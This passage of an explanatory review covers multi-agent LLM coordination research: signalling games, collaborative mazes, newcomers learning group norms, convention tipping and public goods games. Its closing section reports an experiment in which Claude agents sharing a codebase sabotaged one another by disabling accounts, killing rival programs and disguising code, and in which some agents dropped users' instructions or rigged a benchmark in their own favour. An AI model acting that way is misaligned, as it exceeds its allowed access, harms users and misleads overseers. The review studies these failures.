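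Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. A *text agent* plays one role and chooses an action on each of its turns. A *code agent* writes a program in advance for both roles, and the experimenters then combine one half of its program with one half of another agent's.

The text agents' reasoning shows how a failure happens. In one game of Cat and Dog, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice. It wrote that nothing favoured one code over the other and that removing the wall was very safe. But it chose a possible 10 points over a certain 5, and used "on" to mean cat because an action usually goes with the first option. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean dog because a light is a kind of active warning. It never considered declining to guess, and the pair lost 10 points.

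Neither model had grounds for the 75% confidence that signalling requires. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking signalled even less usefully. When Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same position 100 times, these two switched the lamp on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could not learn anything from the light under any code.

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, playing as text agents, had high failure rates in seven of the nine games. Hayler and colleagues set a low threshold for "high" because they expected a reliable agent to almost never fail at games this simple. The rates ranged from 4% to 53% in those seven games and were at most 2% in the other two, the tunnel game and one lever game. These results come from pairs of the same model, so they don't include the added difficulty of playing with an unfamiliar one.

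For code agents, the experiment did separate those two cases. The scores below are averages over five models. The last column gives the score a pair can get without relying on any convention.

| Game | One program in both roles | Same model, separate programs | Different models | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 5 |
| Ten rounds of a similar signalling game | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 | 50 |
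| Tiny Hanabi, original | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 | 8 |
| Tiny Hanabi, two equally good codes | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 8 |

In three of the four games, pairs of different models did worse than if both had taken the safe option. Results also varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Pro wrote Cat and Dog programs that earned a perfect 10 with each other but −1.63 with those of other models. Testing a newcomer only with another instance of the same model would not have revealed this problem. Programs from separate runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.50 with each other, although this figure comes from only three pairs.

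#### Labels that help and labels that mislead

In both versions of Tiny Hanabi, one player holds card 1 or card 2 and chooses action A, B or C, which the other player sees before acting. B is the safe choice. In the version with two equally good codes, the models' programs matched A with 1 and C with 2, following the order of the letters and numbers. Agents that had never trained together therefore used the same code and scored well above the safe score of 8. Agents that ignore labels can't score that high. In the original version, only the opposite pairing, A with 2 and C with 1, always earns 10. Some programs used that pairing and others kept the alphabetical one, so the score fell to 6.48.

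Alphabetical order isn't a dependable guide either. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Katze* comes after *Hund* in German. Some programs put "on" before "off", while others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1.

Hayler and colleagues tested how wording affects text agents by changing "light on" and "light off" in Cat and Dog to "red light" and "blue light" while keeping the payoffs the same. With the new wording, OpenAI's models removed the wall more often, but Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, two smaller models that had played well, removed it less often. When the game was translated into German, Qwen3-14B more often ended it immediately for 1 point. A company makes a similar change when it renames a field in a form or lets two agents read the same website in different languages.

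In another variation, the text agents were told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and in the rest it switched the lamp on for either animal. The models behaved as if they had a fixed convention, although they didn't. If they had a settled idea of the natural code, the information should have helped, because each could rely on its copy to share that idea.

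#### Stronger models and longer reasoning

More capable models did not reliably coordinate better. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think found the best strategy for playing Cat and Dog with a stranger, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has about 70 times as many parameters as Qwen3-14B, did not. Some smaller models did worse with more reasoning. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points at low reasoning effort and 0.86 at high effort, because its longer reasoning more often relied on a shared convention that did not exist.

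The newer models were more likely to remove the wall when they reasoned for longer, but the size of the effect varied. Claude Opus 5 removed it in 0% of cases at low effort, 13% at medium and 74% at high. Grok 4.5 removed it in 26%, 46% and 49% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in 6%, 6% and 11%, far below the 75% of the older GPT-5.2.

These numbers matter more to an operator than the ranking of the models. Upgrading from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol would replace an agent that usually avoids the ambiguous signal with one that usually sends it. Changing Claude Opus 5's effort setting could have a similar effect. In both cases, an earlier test of how the agent handles ambiguity would be out of date.

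### Mazes with half the map missing

The players in these small games can barely communicate. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) studied whether agents do better when they can talk, using 32 language models. Each of two agents received a copy of a generated 6 by 6 maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents could write whatever they liked for up to 50 turns, but they had to agree on each move and were given no convention for naming squares.

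Another model extracted the route from the finished conversation. The main score is the share of the distance to the goal that the pair covered, (*a* − *b*)/*a*, where *a* is the length of the shortest route from the start to the goal and *b* is the distance left at the end. A pair scores 1 if it reaches the goal and less than 0 if it ends farther away than it started.

Davidson and colleagues first had each model solve mazes alone, once with the full map and once with two half-maps. The second test is the important control because it requires the model to combine the same information without a partner. About half the models solved nearly every maze with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse with the two half-maps. When each model then worked with a copy of itself, the performance of almost all of them dropped significantly further.

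The loss was especially large for small models that had been distilled (trained to imitate a larger model). Two copies of GPT-5 nano, which was distilled from GPT-5, scored 0.38 together. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.99, so the loss isn't inevitable. All 32 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do on mazes of this size.

#### Rows and columns

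One conversation between two copies of Grok 3 failed because the agents ordered coordinates differently. Agent A gave each square's row and then its column, but didn't say so, and Agent B assumed the column came first. Their first exchange didn't reveal the mismatch because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order.

Agent A then reported that (1,2) was open, meaning row 1, column 2. Agent B read the coordinates as column 1, row 2, where its own map showed a wall. Agent A added to the confusion by also reporting (2,1) as open, although its map didn't show that square.

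Dates can cause the same trouble in the travel company's chain. The chain would handle 04/04 correctly, as well as 25/04, which has only one possible reading. It would therefore pass a test made up of such dates, but still book the wrong month the first time a customer entered 03/04. The two agents in the maze example were copies of one model, so using the same model throughout a system doesn't guarantee a common format.

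#### Who speaks first

Pairs of different models did better or worse depending on which of them opened the conversation. The clearest case is OpenAI's o3 with the weaker gpt-4.1-mini:

| First speaker | Partner | Average score | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| o3 | gpt-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 52% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 | 31% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | gpt-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

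When o3 opened the conversation, it laid out a complete coordinate system, stated where the agents were and asked for the missing squares. When gpt-4.1-mini opened, it explained the map's symbols but proposed no way to name squares. In the example that Davidson and colleagues give, o3 then partly copied its partner's style. It still suggested coordinates, but planned only the next few steps and no longer tried to establish the whole map. A capable newcomer may likewise pick up a poor way of working from the existing agents, which will usually have settled how they work before it arrives.

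A pair can also do worse than either model does with its own copy. Two copies of Grok 3 scored 0.41 and two of gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.39, but when gpt-4.1-mini opened a conversation with Grok 3, they scored 0.16 and never reached the goal. When Grok 3 opened, they scored 0.42. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, scored only 0.48 with its own copy but 0.86 when Gemini 2.5 Flash opened. Part of the low score with its own copy came from the grading software, which couldn't follow the route when the two copies split up to explore separately. Even so, Claude's score with itself was a poor guide to how it would do with other models.

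Davidson and colleagues also looked for disagreements in 2,628 conversations and found them in about half. After adjusting for the models' strength and developer, they found that the odds of disagreement were 0.60 times as high for identical pairs as for mixed pairs. If a mixed pair disagreed in 50% of its conversations, a comparable identical pair would disagree in about 38%. When identical pairs did disagree, they were about as likely as mixed pairs to argue over strategy or what their terms meant.

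Fewer disagreements don't necessarily mean better work. Conversations that a weak model started also tended to contain fewer disagreements, probably because weak models go along with their partners more readily. Grok 3 mini, one of the best partners in the study, challenged its partners' incorrect moves. An operator who picks a new agent because it rarely disagrees with the existing ones could be choosing an agent that doesn't challenge their mistakes.

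### From two strangers to a running system

These designs are good at separating the ability to coordinate from other abilities. The solo mazes show that a model can do the task alone, and Cat and Dog is such a small game that pairs have few ways to fail other than by not coordinating.

The two players in these experiments are new to each other and start at the same time. Neither has a history with other agents, and no third agent depends on their conventions. Ramesh and colleagues did test teams of up to five, and the best models' scores tended to fall as the teams grew.

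Hayler and colleagues' games were also short, lasting one to ten rounds or a few dozen moves, and the agents kept no memory between games. One-off games may therefore exaggerate the problem. In the ten-round signalling game, text agents could work out a code as they played, and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 out of 100 when paired with a copy of itself, compared with 50 for playing safe every time. A booking agent that handles hundreds of requests would have far more chances to learn.

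However, the game shows the score after every round. A payment agent may never find out that it misunderstood a request, and if no one corrects the mistake, repeating it could make a bad convention permanent. Davidson and colleagues expect the gap to be wider in real work than in mazes, for instance when two coding agents can each see only some of a project's files. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

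Mistakes also had no real consequences. A wrong guess took 10 points from a score, and the models had the exact value of every outcome. A deployed agent has to estimate how harmful a misunderstanding would be. It might act more carefully when real money is involved, or it might fail to recognize a risky decision. The failure rates therefore don't show how often a deployed pair will fail, but they do support using cross-play to test new agents before admitting them to a system.

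### Two remedies

#### A strong opening

Because the first message mattered so much, Davidson and colleagues tried using a strong model only at the start, a method they call *relay inference*. o3 began a maze conversation with a weaker model, and a copy of the weaker model replaced o3 after two, four, six or eight turns. They also tested the reverse, with o3 replacing one of two weak models at the same points. They ran each condition at least 100 times.

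A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of both weak models tested, gpt-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and closed much of the gap. The message supplied a way of naming squares that the weaker models could then follow. It could not have contained the solution, because o3 had seen only its own half of the map.

Bringing in o3 helped less the longer the weak models had already talked. Davidson and colleagues think o3 was probably copying habits from the conversation. There may also be a simpler reason, since stepping into a wall ended the game and o3 couldn't undo its predecessors' moves.

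Of these experiments, the late replacement is the closest to a newcomer joining work in progress, and its result is discouraging for an operator who hopes to repair a confused system by adding a better agent. A simpler measure might be to use an opening message, as in the earlier experiment. When the booking agent joins the travel company, a strong model or a person could first send every agent the date format, the required fields and the meaning of each status. Nobody has shown that this works as well for agents with settled habits as it did for agents starting afresh.

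#### Shared written principles

Hayler and colleagues gave both agents the same short set of general instructions, which they call a *coordination-friendly definition*. Their version told the agent to reject any action that relied on an arbitrary convention. The agent had to check whether an equivalent signalling code would work just as well, or whether the two players could swap roles. The instructions didn't mention lamps, cats or dogs.

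The text worked almost perfectly in Cat and Dog. When Grok 4.1 Fast played as a text agent with a copy of itself, its average score rose from −0.75 to 5.00, and its failure rate fell from 53% to zero. Hayler and colleagues then ran all 16 pairings of four models from different companies, with five games for each. Average scores ranged from −1 to 7 without the text, and every pairing scored exactly 5 with it. Showing the models examples of good coordination in other games was much less effective, and scores still ranged from −1 to 7. The text also raised the score of programs that different models had written from −0.51 to 4.46.

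Results elsewhere were mixed. For text agents, the instructions reduced the failure rate in six of the nine games with Grok 4.1 Fast and in five with GPT-5.2. For code agents, they narrowed the gap between self-play and cross-play only in Cat and Dog and in a game where the label on one lever competed with a slightly better payoff on another. In the version of Tiny Hanabi where alphabetical order had helped unfamiliar agents agree, the score for different models playing together dropped from 9.53 to 7.10 with the instructions.

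The main side effect was too much caution. In the ten-round signalling game, Grok 4.1 Fast's average fell from 95.8 to exactly 50 because the agents played safe in every round and never built up a code. On the bridge, the agents sometimes waited for each other to go first, and the failure rate rose from 14% to 30%. The average score still improved from −150 to −16, because a stalled crossing loses about 20 points and a collapse loses 1,000. Whether an operator should accept this trade-off depends on whether delays or wrong actions do more harm in its system.

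Hayler and colleagues also had a language model write and revise the principles automatically, keeping the versions that scored best. The resulting text was about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten one and told agents to prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible interpretations by the partner. It improved on the handwritten text for Grok 4.1 Fast and brought modest gains for programs from different models, but neither version raised the scores of text agents in a reduced version of Hanabi. Most failures in that game came from mismatched conventions, such as one player assuming that every hinted card was meant to be played when the other did not.

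Both players had the same text in all of these tests. An operator that controls every agent in the chain could arrange this, but one whose agent deals with a hotel's agent can usually instruct only its own agent. That may be enough if the newcomer sends the messages, since an unambiguous date like "3 April" helps any reader. If the newcomer receives an ambiguous message, being cautious won't make the message clearer. It needs a way to ask the sender what the message means, which Bob didn't have in Cat and Dog.

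## Experiments with a newcomer in an established group

An agent that joins a running system may either learn the existing agents' settled habits or change them. Researchers have mostly studied these two outcomes separately.

### Does the newcomer learn the group's ways?

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) built the closest laboratory model of a newcomer joining an established group. Two incumbents, both running GPT-5 nano, debated difficult multiple-choice questions. The experimenters gave them a rule to follow in every message and had them shut out anyone who broke it. The newcomer, which ran Google's small Gemma 3 4B, was not given the rule. It was instructed to debate with the others and to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if they stopped engaging.

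The experiment's 48 rules were all arbitrary, so that no model could have learned them in training. Some required a symbol or a phrase, such as a check mark or "Great question!" at the start. Others limited message length or replaced a common word with an invented one, such as "drendal" for "and".

The agents debated 50 questions for three rounds each. The newcomer mostly watched the incumbents at first and took part more often over time. If its latest message obeyed the rule, the incumbents shared their reasoning, which made the newcomer's answers more accurate. If the message broke the rule, each incumbent replied "No response." and gave no explanation. Groups of people also often enforce norms by ignoring an offender.

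#### Why memory was not enough

In the simplest version, the newcomer's instructions also included a record of its last ten debates. This gave it the evidence it needed, because it could compare the messages that got an answer with those that didn't. It still rarely followed the rule, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Wynn and colleagues also tried this version with Claude Sonnet, a far stronger model, which largely failed too.

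They conclude that an agent needs a separate component for learning norms, which they call a *normative module*. It edits the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They built four kinds. *Direct Edit* rewrites the draft to resemble the incumbents' messages. *Infer + Edit* writes down the rule it detects, then applies it. *Contrastive* compares accepted messages with rejected ones. *Theory of Mind* estimates what each incumbent believes the rule is and revises those estimates after every debate.

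The newcomer was the same small model throughout, but the model that edited its messages varied. With Gemma 4 31B in the editing module, the newcomer's messages followed the rule in 69% of rounds on average, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 nano. Direct Edit was the most reliable design, at 61%. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B but only 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B, probably because a wrong guess about the rule spoils every later edit. None of the modules ran on a leading model, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the best current agents would do.

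The comparison also doesn't show whether the modules themselves helped or the instructions that came with them did. Each module came with an instruction to match the incumbents' messages or to look for a hidden rule. The memory-only newcomer had no such instruction and may have treated the silence as a reason to argue more politely. Testing a newcomer with memory and one extra sentence, "this group has a rule you must discover", would have shown whether an instruction alone was enough.

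Some rules were much harder than others. On average, newcomers followed rules that called for a single symbol or phrase 61% of the time, rules that governed the whole message 32% of the time, and rules that required an exact count 17% of the time. Differences between near-identical rules were sometimes just as large. Qwen3 8B with Direct Edit began its messages with "gramblix" in 62% of rounds when that was the rule, but with "zorbax" in only 2% when that was the rule. An operator therefore can't assume that a newcomer that follows one of the group's rules will follow another.

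#### Copying the habits along with the rule

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual incumbents habits that nobody enforced. The modules that followed the real rule most often also copied the most habits, which a newcomer that understood the penalty would have ignored. Many modules copied habits more often than they followed the rule. The two designs that took penalties into account copied habits somewhat less.

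In one debate, the rule was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module wrote that every message needed a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", and it made up a purpose for each, for example that stars marked secondary points. In another debate, the incumbents required a star, but the Contrastive module identified "velmish" as the requirement instead.

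A stray star is harmless, but a newcomer could pick up a harmful habit in the same way. If the travel company's request agent happens to copy the finance director into every message, a newcomer may start doing it too, and send the director passport numbers that the director has no reason to see.

Children also copy pointless actions, but they copy fewer when copying has a downside. To test for the same effect, the experimenters limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave incumbents habits that used up many words, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. Both the newcomer and its module knew about the limit. Accuracy and rule-following fell steeply for nearly every combination, and both dropped by more than half with Gemma 4 31B. Wynn and colleagues take this as evidence that the modules kept copying. That is the most likely explanation, although the sonnets in the transcripts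 may also have made the real rule harder to spot.

The experimenters withheld the rule from the newcomer on purpose, but an operator that knows the rule can write it into the newcomer's instructions. The results therefore matter most for norms that nobody has written down or that belong to another organisation's agents. They can't show whether a newcomer changes a group, because the experimenters gave the incumbents their rule and no reason to drop it.

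### Does the newcomer change the group?

#### How a convention forms

A convention that the agents worked out themselves may be easier to disturb. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses the *naming game* to study how such conventions form and break. In the standard version, the population is 24 copies of one language model. At each step a program picks two of them at random, and each chooses a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent then sees what its partner chose and remembers its last five encounters. Nobody tells the agents that they belong to a population, and they earn nothing extra for agreement across the whole group.

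Populations of all four models tested still settled on a single letter. Three of the models did so within 15 rounds, where a round has as many encounters as there are agents.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. When the only options were Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time in its first encounter, indistinguishable from an even split. After a match it almost always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched to its partner's. The bias appeared in the third encounter. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, it chose Q only 45% of the time. M therefore became slightly more common, more agents matched on it, and its lead grew. Testing one agent with an empty memory would not have revealed this bias.

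Critics objected that the result is trivial, because an agent whose history contains a single word will repeat it. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that this objection overlooks the collective bias and the finding that small groups could overturn an established convention. The argument is persuasive on bias, since repetition explains why a population keeps using a letter but not why populations settle on M more often than Q.

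Group size can also affect which convention a group adopts. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested four models in simulated populations, using eleven pairs of words. Larger groups settled on the same word more consistently across runs. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest size plotted and in all runs at the largest. In one case, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Adding an agent could therefore change which convention a new group is likely to adopt. These populations started without a convention, however, so the result doesn't show that adding agents would upset an existing one.

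#### How many agents it takes to overturn one

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested an established convention by filling every agent's memory with successful matches on one letter. They then introduced *committed* agents, which always played the other letter. The whole population switched to that letter when the share of committed agents was above a certain threshold, and stayed mixed when it was below.

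The share of committed agents needed to flip a population depended on the model and on which letter the population had settled on first. A letter that tended to win from a fresh start was harder to dislodge. A committed group of 2% was enough to flip a Llama 3 70B population, which means a single agent in a population of 48. Flipping a Llama 2 70B population took as much as 67%, so the committed agents were no longer a minority. Llama 3.1 70B populations switched away from their weaker letter without any committed agents. Similar experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%.

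A booking agent that always puts the month first, whatever its partners do, is a committed agent in this sense. The existing agents could gradually adopt its format, but this would be harder in many workplaces than in the game. Every mismatch in the game immediately lowered an agent's score, whereas a payment agent may never learn that it misread a date.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, asked what happens after the committed agents leave. In their experiment each of 50 copies of a model supports one of two positions, A or B. At each step one agent sees what all the others support and states its own position again. It has no memory of earlier steps. If *m* is the share supporting A minus the share supporting B, the chance that the agent picks A closely follows

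*P*(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

Here β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and *h* measures its own leaning towards A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent picks A 69% of the time in an evenly divided group, but only 4% of the time if everyone else supports B. A group that reaches B will therefore tend to stay there, even though every member leans towards A. With *h* = 0.5, an agent would pick A 12% of the time when everyone else supports B. Each agent that switches to A makes another switch more likely, and the group returns to A. For β = 2, the boundary between these two cases is at *h* ≈ 0.27.

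De Marzo and colleagues measured β and *h* for nine models on 100 pairs of positions. Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck on the position they did not favour in more than 60% of the pairs, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

They then added stubborn agents to the group and later removed them. When the question was whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, 35 stubborn agents turned 50 ordinary ones against the position they normally favoured, and the ordinary agents kept the new position after the stubborn ones were removed. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

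If a running system behaves like the first case, removing a harmful newcomer won't undo its influence, because the incumbents now keep one another in the new state. A rollback would also have to reset what the incumbents see and remember. One stubborn newcomer among 50 has far less influence than 35, but a vendor that updates the model behind many agents at once could introduce nearly that many.

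#### Newcomers that can be persuaded

Unlike committed agents, which never learn, most newcomers can respond to the group. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) tests newcomers of this kind in a public goods game. Twelve agents play in groups of four. In each round, an agent receives 10 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common fund, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and divide equally. Each token contributed brings the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the contributor, so an agent earns more in that round by keeping its tokens and sharing in what the others contribute.

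At round 10 or round 20, the experimenters replaced four of the twelve agents with new ones that treated half the usual contribution as appropriate. This resembles an operator changing the model in a third of its agents. Contributions fell at once, then the newcomers moved towards the group's norm. Five rounds after the replacement, the gap had almost closed when the change came at round 20, but some of it remained when the change came at round 10. Norms seem to have been more resilient when they had longer to settle, at least among the small models in these runs.

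Recovery was best when the agents could discuss each round before contributing. Agents could also rate one another, and a bad rating made it harder to join a good group. Ratings alone did little to make low contributors give more. Discussion had a much stronger effect (a coefficient of 0.39, against 0.07 for ratings), presumably because low contributors learned from it what the others expected, which the newcomer in Wynn and colleagues' experiment had to infer from silence.

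*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar game to see how a selfish model behaves among cooperative ones. Five agents each receive 20 tokens a round for 20 rounds. Some groups elect a manager, who sees every contribution and can fine or reward individual members. Qwen Plus never contributed anything when it played only with copies of itself, without communication or a manager. In groups with four other models, free discussion and an elected manager, it contributed in every round and gave 18.96 tokens on average.

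That change appears to have come from communication, enforcement and the presence of other models. When Qwen's copies could talk, they contributed in 62% of cases even without a manager, though they often promised more than they gave. With a manager but no other models, the rate was 56–76%.

When the manager was removed from the mixed groups, the cooperation rate barely changed in the one mix without Qwen but fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included it. Where Qwen was grouped with Grok 3, the other model that cooperated little by itself, both models' contributions fell towards zero by the last round. Four Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, however, kept a single Qwen agent cooperating without a manager, with a cooperation rate of 99.5%.

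Seyedin and colleagues conclude that peers can contain one defector but not two. Their results suggest that containment also depends on which models the peers are. One of the mixes that lost at least 9 points contained Qwen but not Grok, and its other members included DeepSeek V3, which had cooperated only 64% of the time among copies of itself.

Incumbents may also be poor at disciplining a newcomer that exploits them. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had smaller open models play a repeated two-player game in which each player can gain by betraying the other. Models tuned to follow instructions were often slow to retaliate. Models trained to reason at length tended to pursue short-term gains, but several of them became more cooperative when reminded to think about the total over all rounds.

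#### One missing payment

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which one missing contribution can ruin the group, whereas in a public goods game it reduces everyone's return a little. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds a player pays 0, 2 or 4 into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose everything with a probability *p* that the experimenters set in advance.

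The six players reach the 120-unit target exactly if each contributes 2 units in all ten rounds. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite plays almost exactly this way, and six copies of it reached the target in every game. When Qwen3-235B replaced one copy, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool at 118 when the others could no longer make up the difference. In games where the pool was one round of equal contributions short before the last round, Qwen contributed nothing 92% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Gemini.

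Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 coped with the same newcomer because they usually contributed more than necessary. This safety margin can be wasteful. Six Grok agents earned an average of only 5 units each, compared with 20 for the Gemini groups. A newcomer can also help a weak group. Qwen agents almost never reached the target by themselves, but five of them succeeded in most games when one Grok agent joined them. However, most other models contributed less as the number of Grok agents rose.

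Qwen's failure also depended on the prompt. After the experimenters deleted two phrases that suggested an equal split, groups of Qwen agents contributed more and reached the target. An operator who edits a shared instruction could therefore create or remove this kind of failure without changing any model.

This result seems to contradict Seyedin and colleagues, who found that a Qwen model adopted the behaviour of a cooperative majority. However, the two studies used different models and measures, and the agents in the second game could neither talk nor punish. Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation. By that standard, a group in which five agents contribute every round and the sixth skips only the last round cooperates in 59 of 60 decisions (98%) but still misses its target. An operator therefore needs to know whether its system tolerates small shortfalls before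 relying on a high average cooperation rate.

#### Copying whoever does best

A newcomer's influence can also spread when users adopt an agent that seems to do well for others. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated this process with 512 users. Three models first wrote strategies as computer programs, under instructions that favoured either the group or the agent itself. The strategies then played in groups of 4 or 64. After each generation, every user compared results with one other user and was more likely to copy that user's model and type of instruction if that user had earned more. A small share of users changed at random.

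The table gives the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare is measured on a scale from 0%, the worst possible total for the group, to 100%, the best. In the common pool game, agents harvest a resource that regrows only if they leave enough of it.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with group-minded agents, groups of 4 | Users with group-minded agents, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
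| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Selfish agents spread because, within any one group, an agent that contributes less ends up with more than its partners. Small groups offer some protection because a few of them, by chance, consist entirely of cooperative agents, which do so well that other users copy them. A group of 64 will almost never be entirely cooperative by chance.

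Huynh and colleagues ran a similar simulation with payoffs from their own game and found that having more agents could help. When the whole population was one group of six, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least. At a 90% risk of disaster, groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model had been picked at random. With 30 agents playing in random groups of six, copying favoured the reliable Gemini model at moderate and high risk.

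Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups that play together, while Huynh and colleagues kept those groups at six and enlarged the population around them. In a larger population, an agent's record includes games in many groups, so belonging to a successful group improves that record. An operator that ranks agents by their individual results within one team will tend to keep the free rider. The operator would do better to compare whole teams' results with and without the candidate.

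### When the group absorbs the newcomer

The experiments differ in how many agents were new, whether the group already had settled habits, and whether the new agents could change their behaviour.

| Experiment | New or different agents | Settled group? | Could they adapt? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flint Ashery and colleagues | 2% to 67%, depending on model and letter | Yes | No | The group switched |
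| De Marzo and colleagues, gender or sex | 35 beside 50 | Yes | No | The group switched for good |
| De Marzo and colleagues, energy | 225 beside 50 | Yes | No | The group returned to its old position |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | 4 of 12 | Yes | Yes | The newcomers moved towards the group |
| Seyedin and colleagues, with manager | 1 of 5 | No | Yes | The selfish model cooperated |
| Huynh and colleagues, among Gemini agents | 1 of 6 | No | Yes, but it still skipped the last payment | The group usually failed |

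These outcomes depended on more than the number of newcomers. A third of a group could be new without lasting harm when the newcomers listened, but one agent in 48 was enough to tip the group when it never gave way and the incumbents' convention was weak. A group is most likely to absorb a newcomer that can adapt, if its members tell it what they expect and can penalise it for ignoring them. It also helps if the incumbents already favour their current behaviour and the task can tolerate a mistake. A newcomer is more likely to tip the group when it is rigid, the incumbents copy whatever they see around them, or success depends on every contribution.

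Adaptability can also be a disadvantage. The newcomers that Wynn and colleagues studied adapted to everything, including habits that served no purpose, and an agent like that would adapt just as easily to a group with bad habits.

In nearly all these games, the agents had the same job and met random partners or the whole group, so a newcomer's share of the population was roughly its share of what each incumbent saw. In a chain, the two shares can be very different. The new booking agent is one of four agents in the travel company, but every request that reaches the payment agent now comes from it. The thresholds from the naming game could therefore badly understate its influence on the payment agent.

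## Experiments on conflict, collusion and shared error among agents

In most of the games described so far, an agent could hurt the others only by lowering a score. Agents doing real work share files, accounts and budgets, so they can also undo each other's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments that gave Claude models this kind of access. Most of these experiments started several copies of one model at the same time, so no copy had an incumbent's habits, permissions or unfinished work. They are more direct evidence of what can go wrong between agents than of what changes when a new one arrives. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to vary more than its copies did.

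### Three agents, one codebase

In one experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same Python server software in a different programming language. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the software was on a fourth that all three could change. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic watched them over four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model.

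All the models quickly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They protected their own work and sabotaged the other agents' work by disabling accounts, repeatedly shutting down rival programs and disguising their own code as another agent's. Yet each agent was only trying to finish an ordinary job, and any of them could have asked a human which language to use.

Anthropic sorted the conflicts into four kinds by how they ended: by force, when one agent locked the others out; by passivity, when all but one gave up; in a truce that every agent accepted; or without a resolution. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a resolution. In many of the truces, the agents apologised in written notes, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in.

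The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some of its runs, one agent won by force, then reversed the lockout before the truce. An operator would care about the damage done in between, which the final outcome doesn't record. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action sooner.

Agents can also reach a truce that fails some of their users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which programming language ran fastest, and the losers dropped their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

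This experiment comes closest, among Anthropic's, to adding a new agent without telling the existing ones. If the travel company's new booking agent starts editing a price file that an existing agent maintains, each may treat the other's changes as a fault or an attack. The agents in the experiment could lock one another out only because they had administrator rights on the shared machine. Anthropic did not report whether telling the agents about one another in advance would have prevented the conflict, although this is one of the easiest precautions an operator could take.

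Agents that share a goal can also interfere with one another's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together for 12 hours. Larger groups got a smaller fraction of their proposed code changes into the finished program, and the fraction fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, these two models proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them, often because the changes clashed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

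### When agents compete for a limited resource

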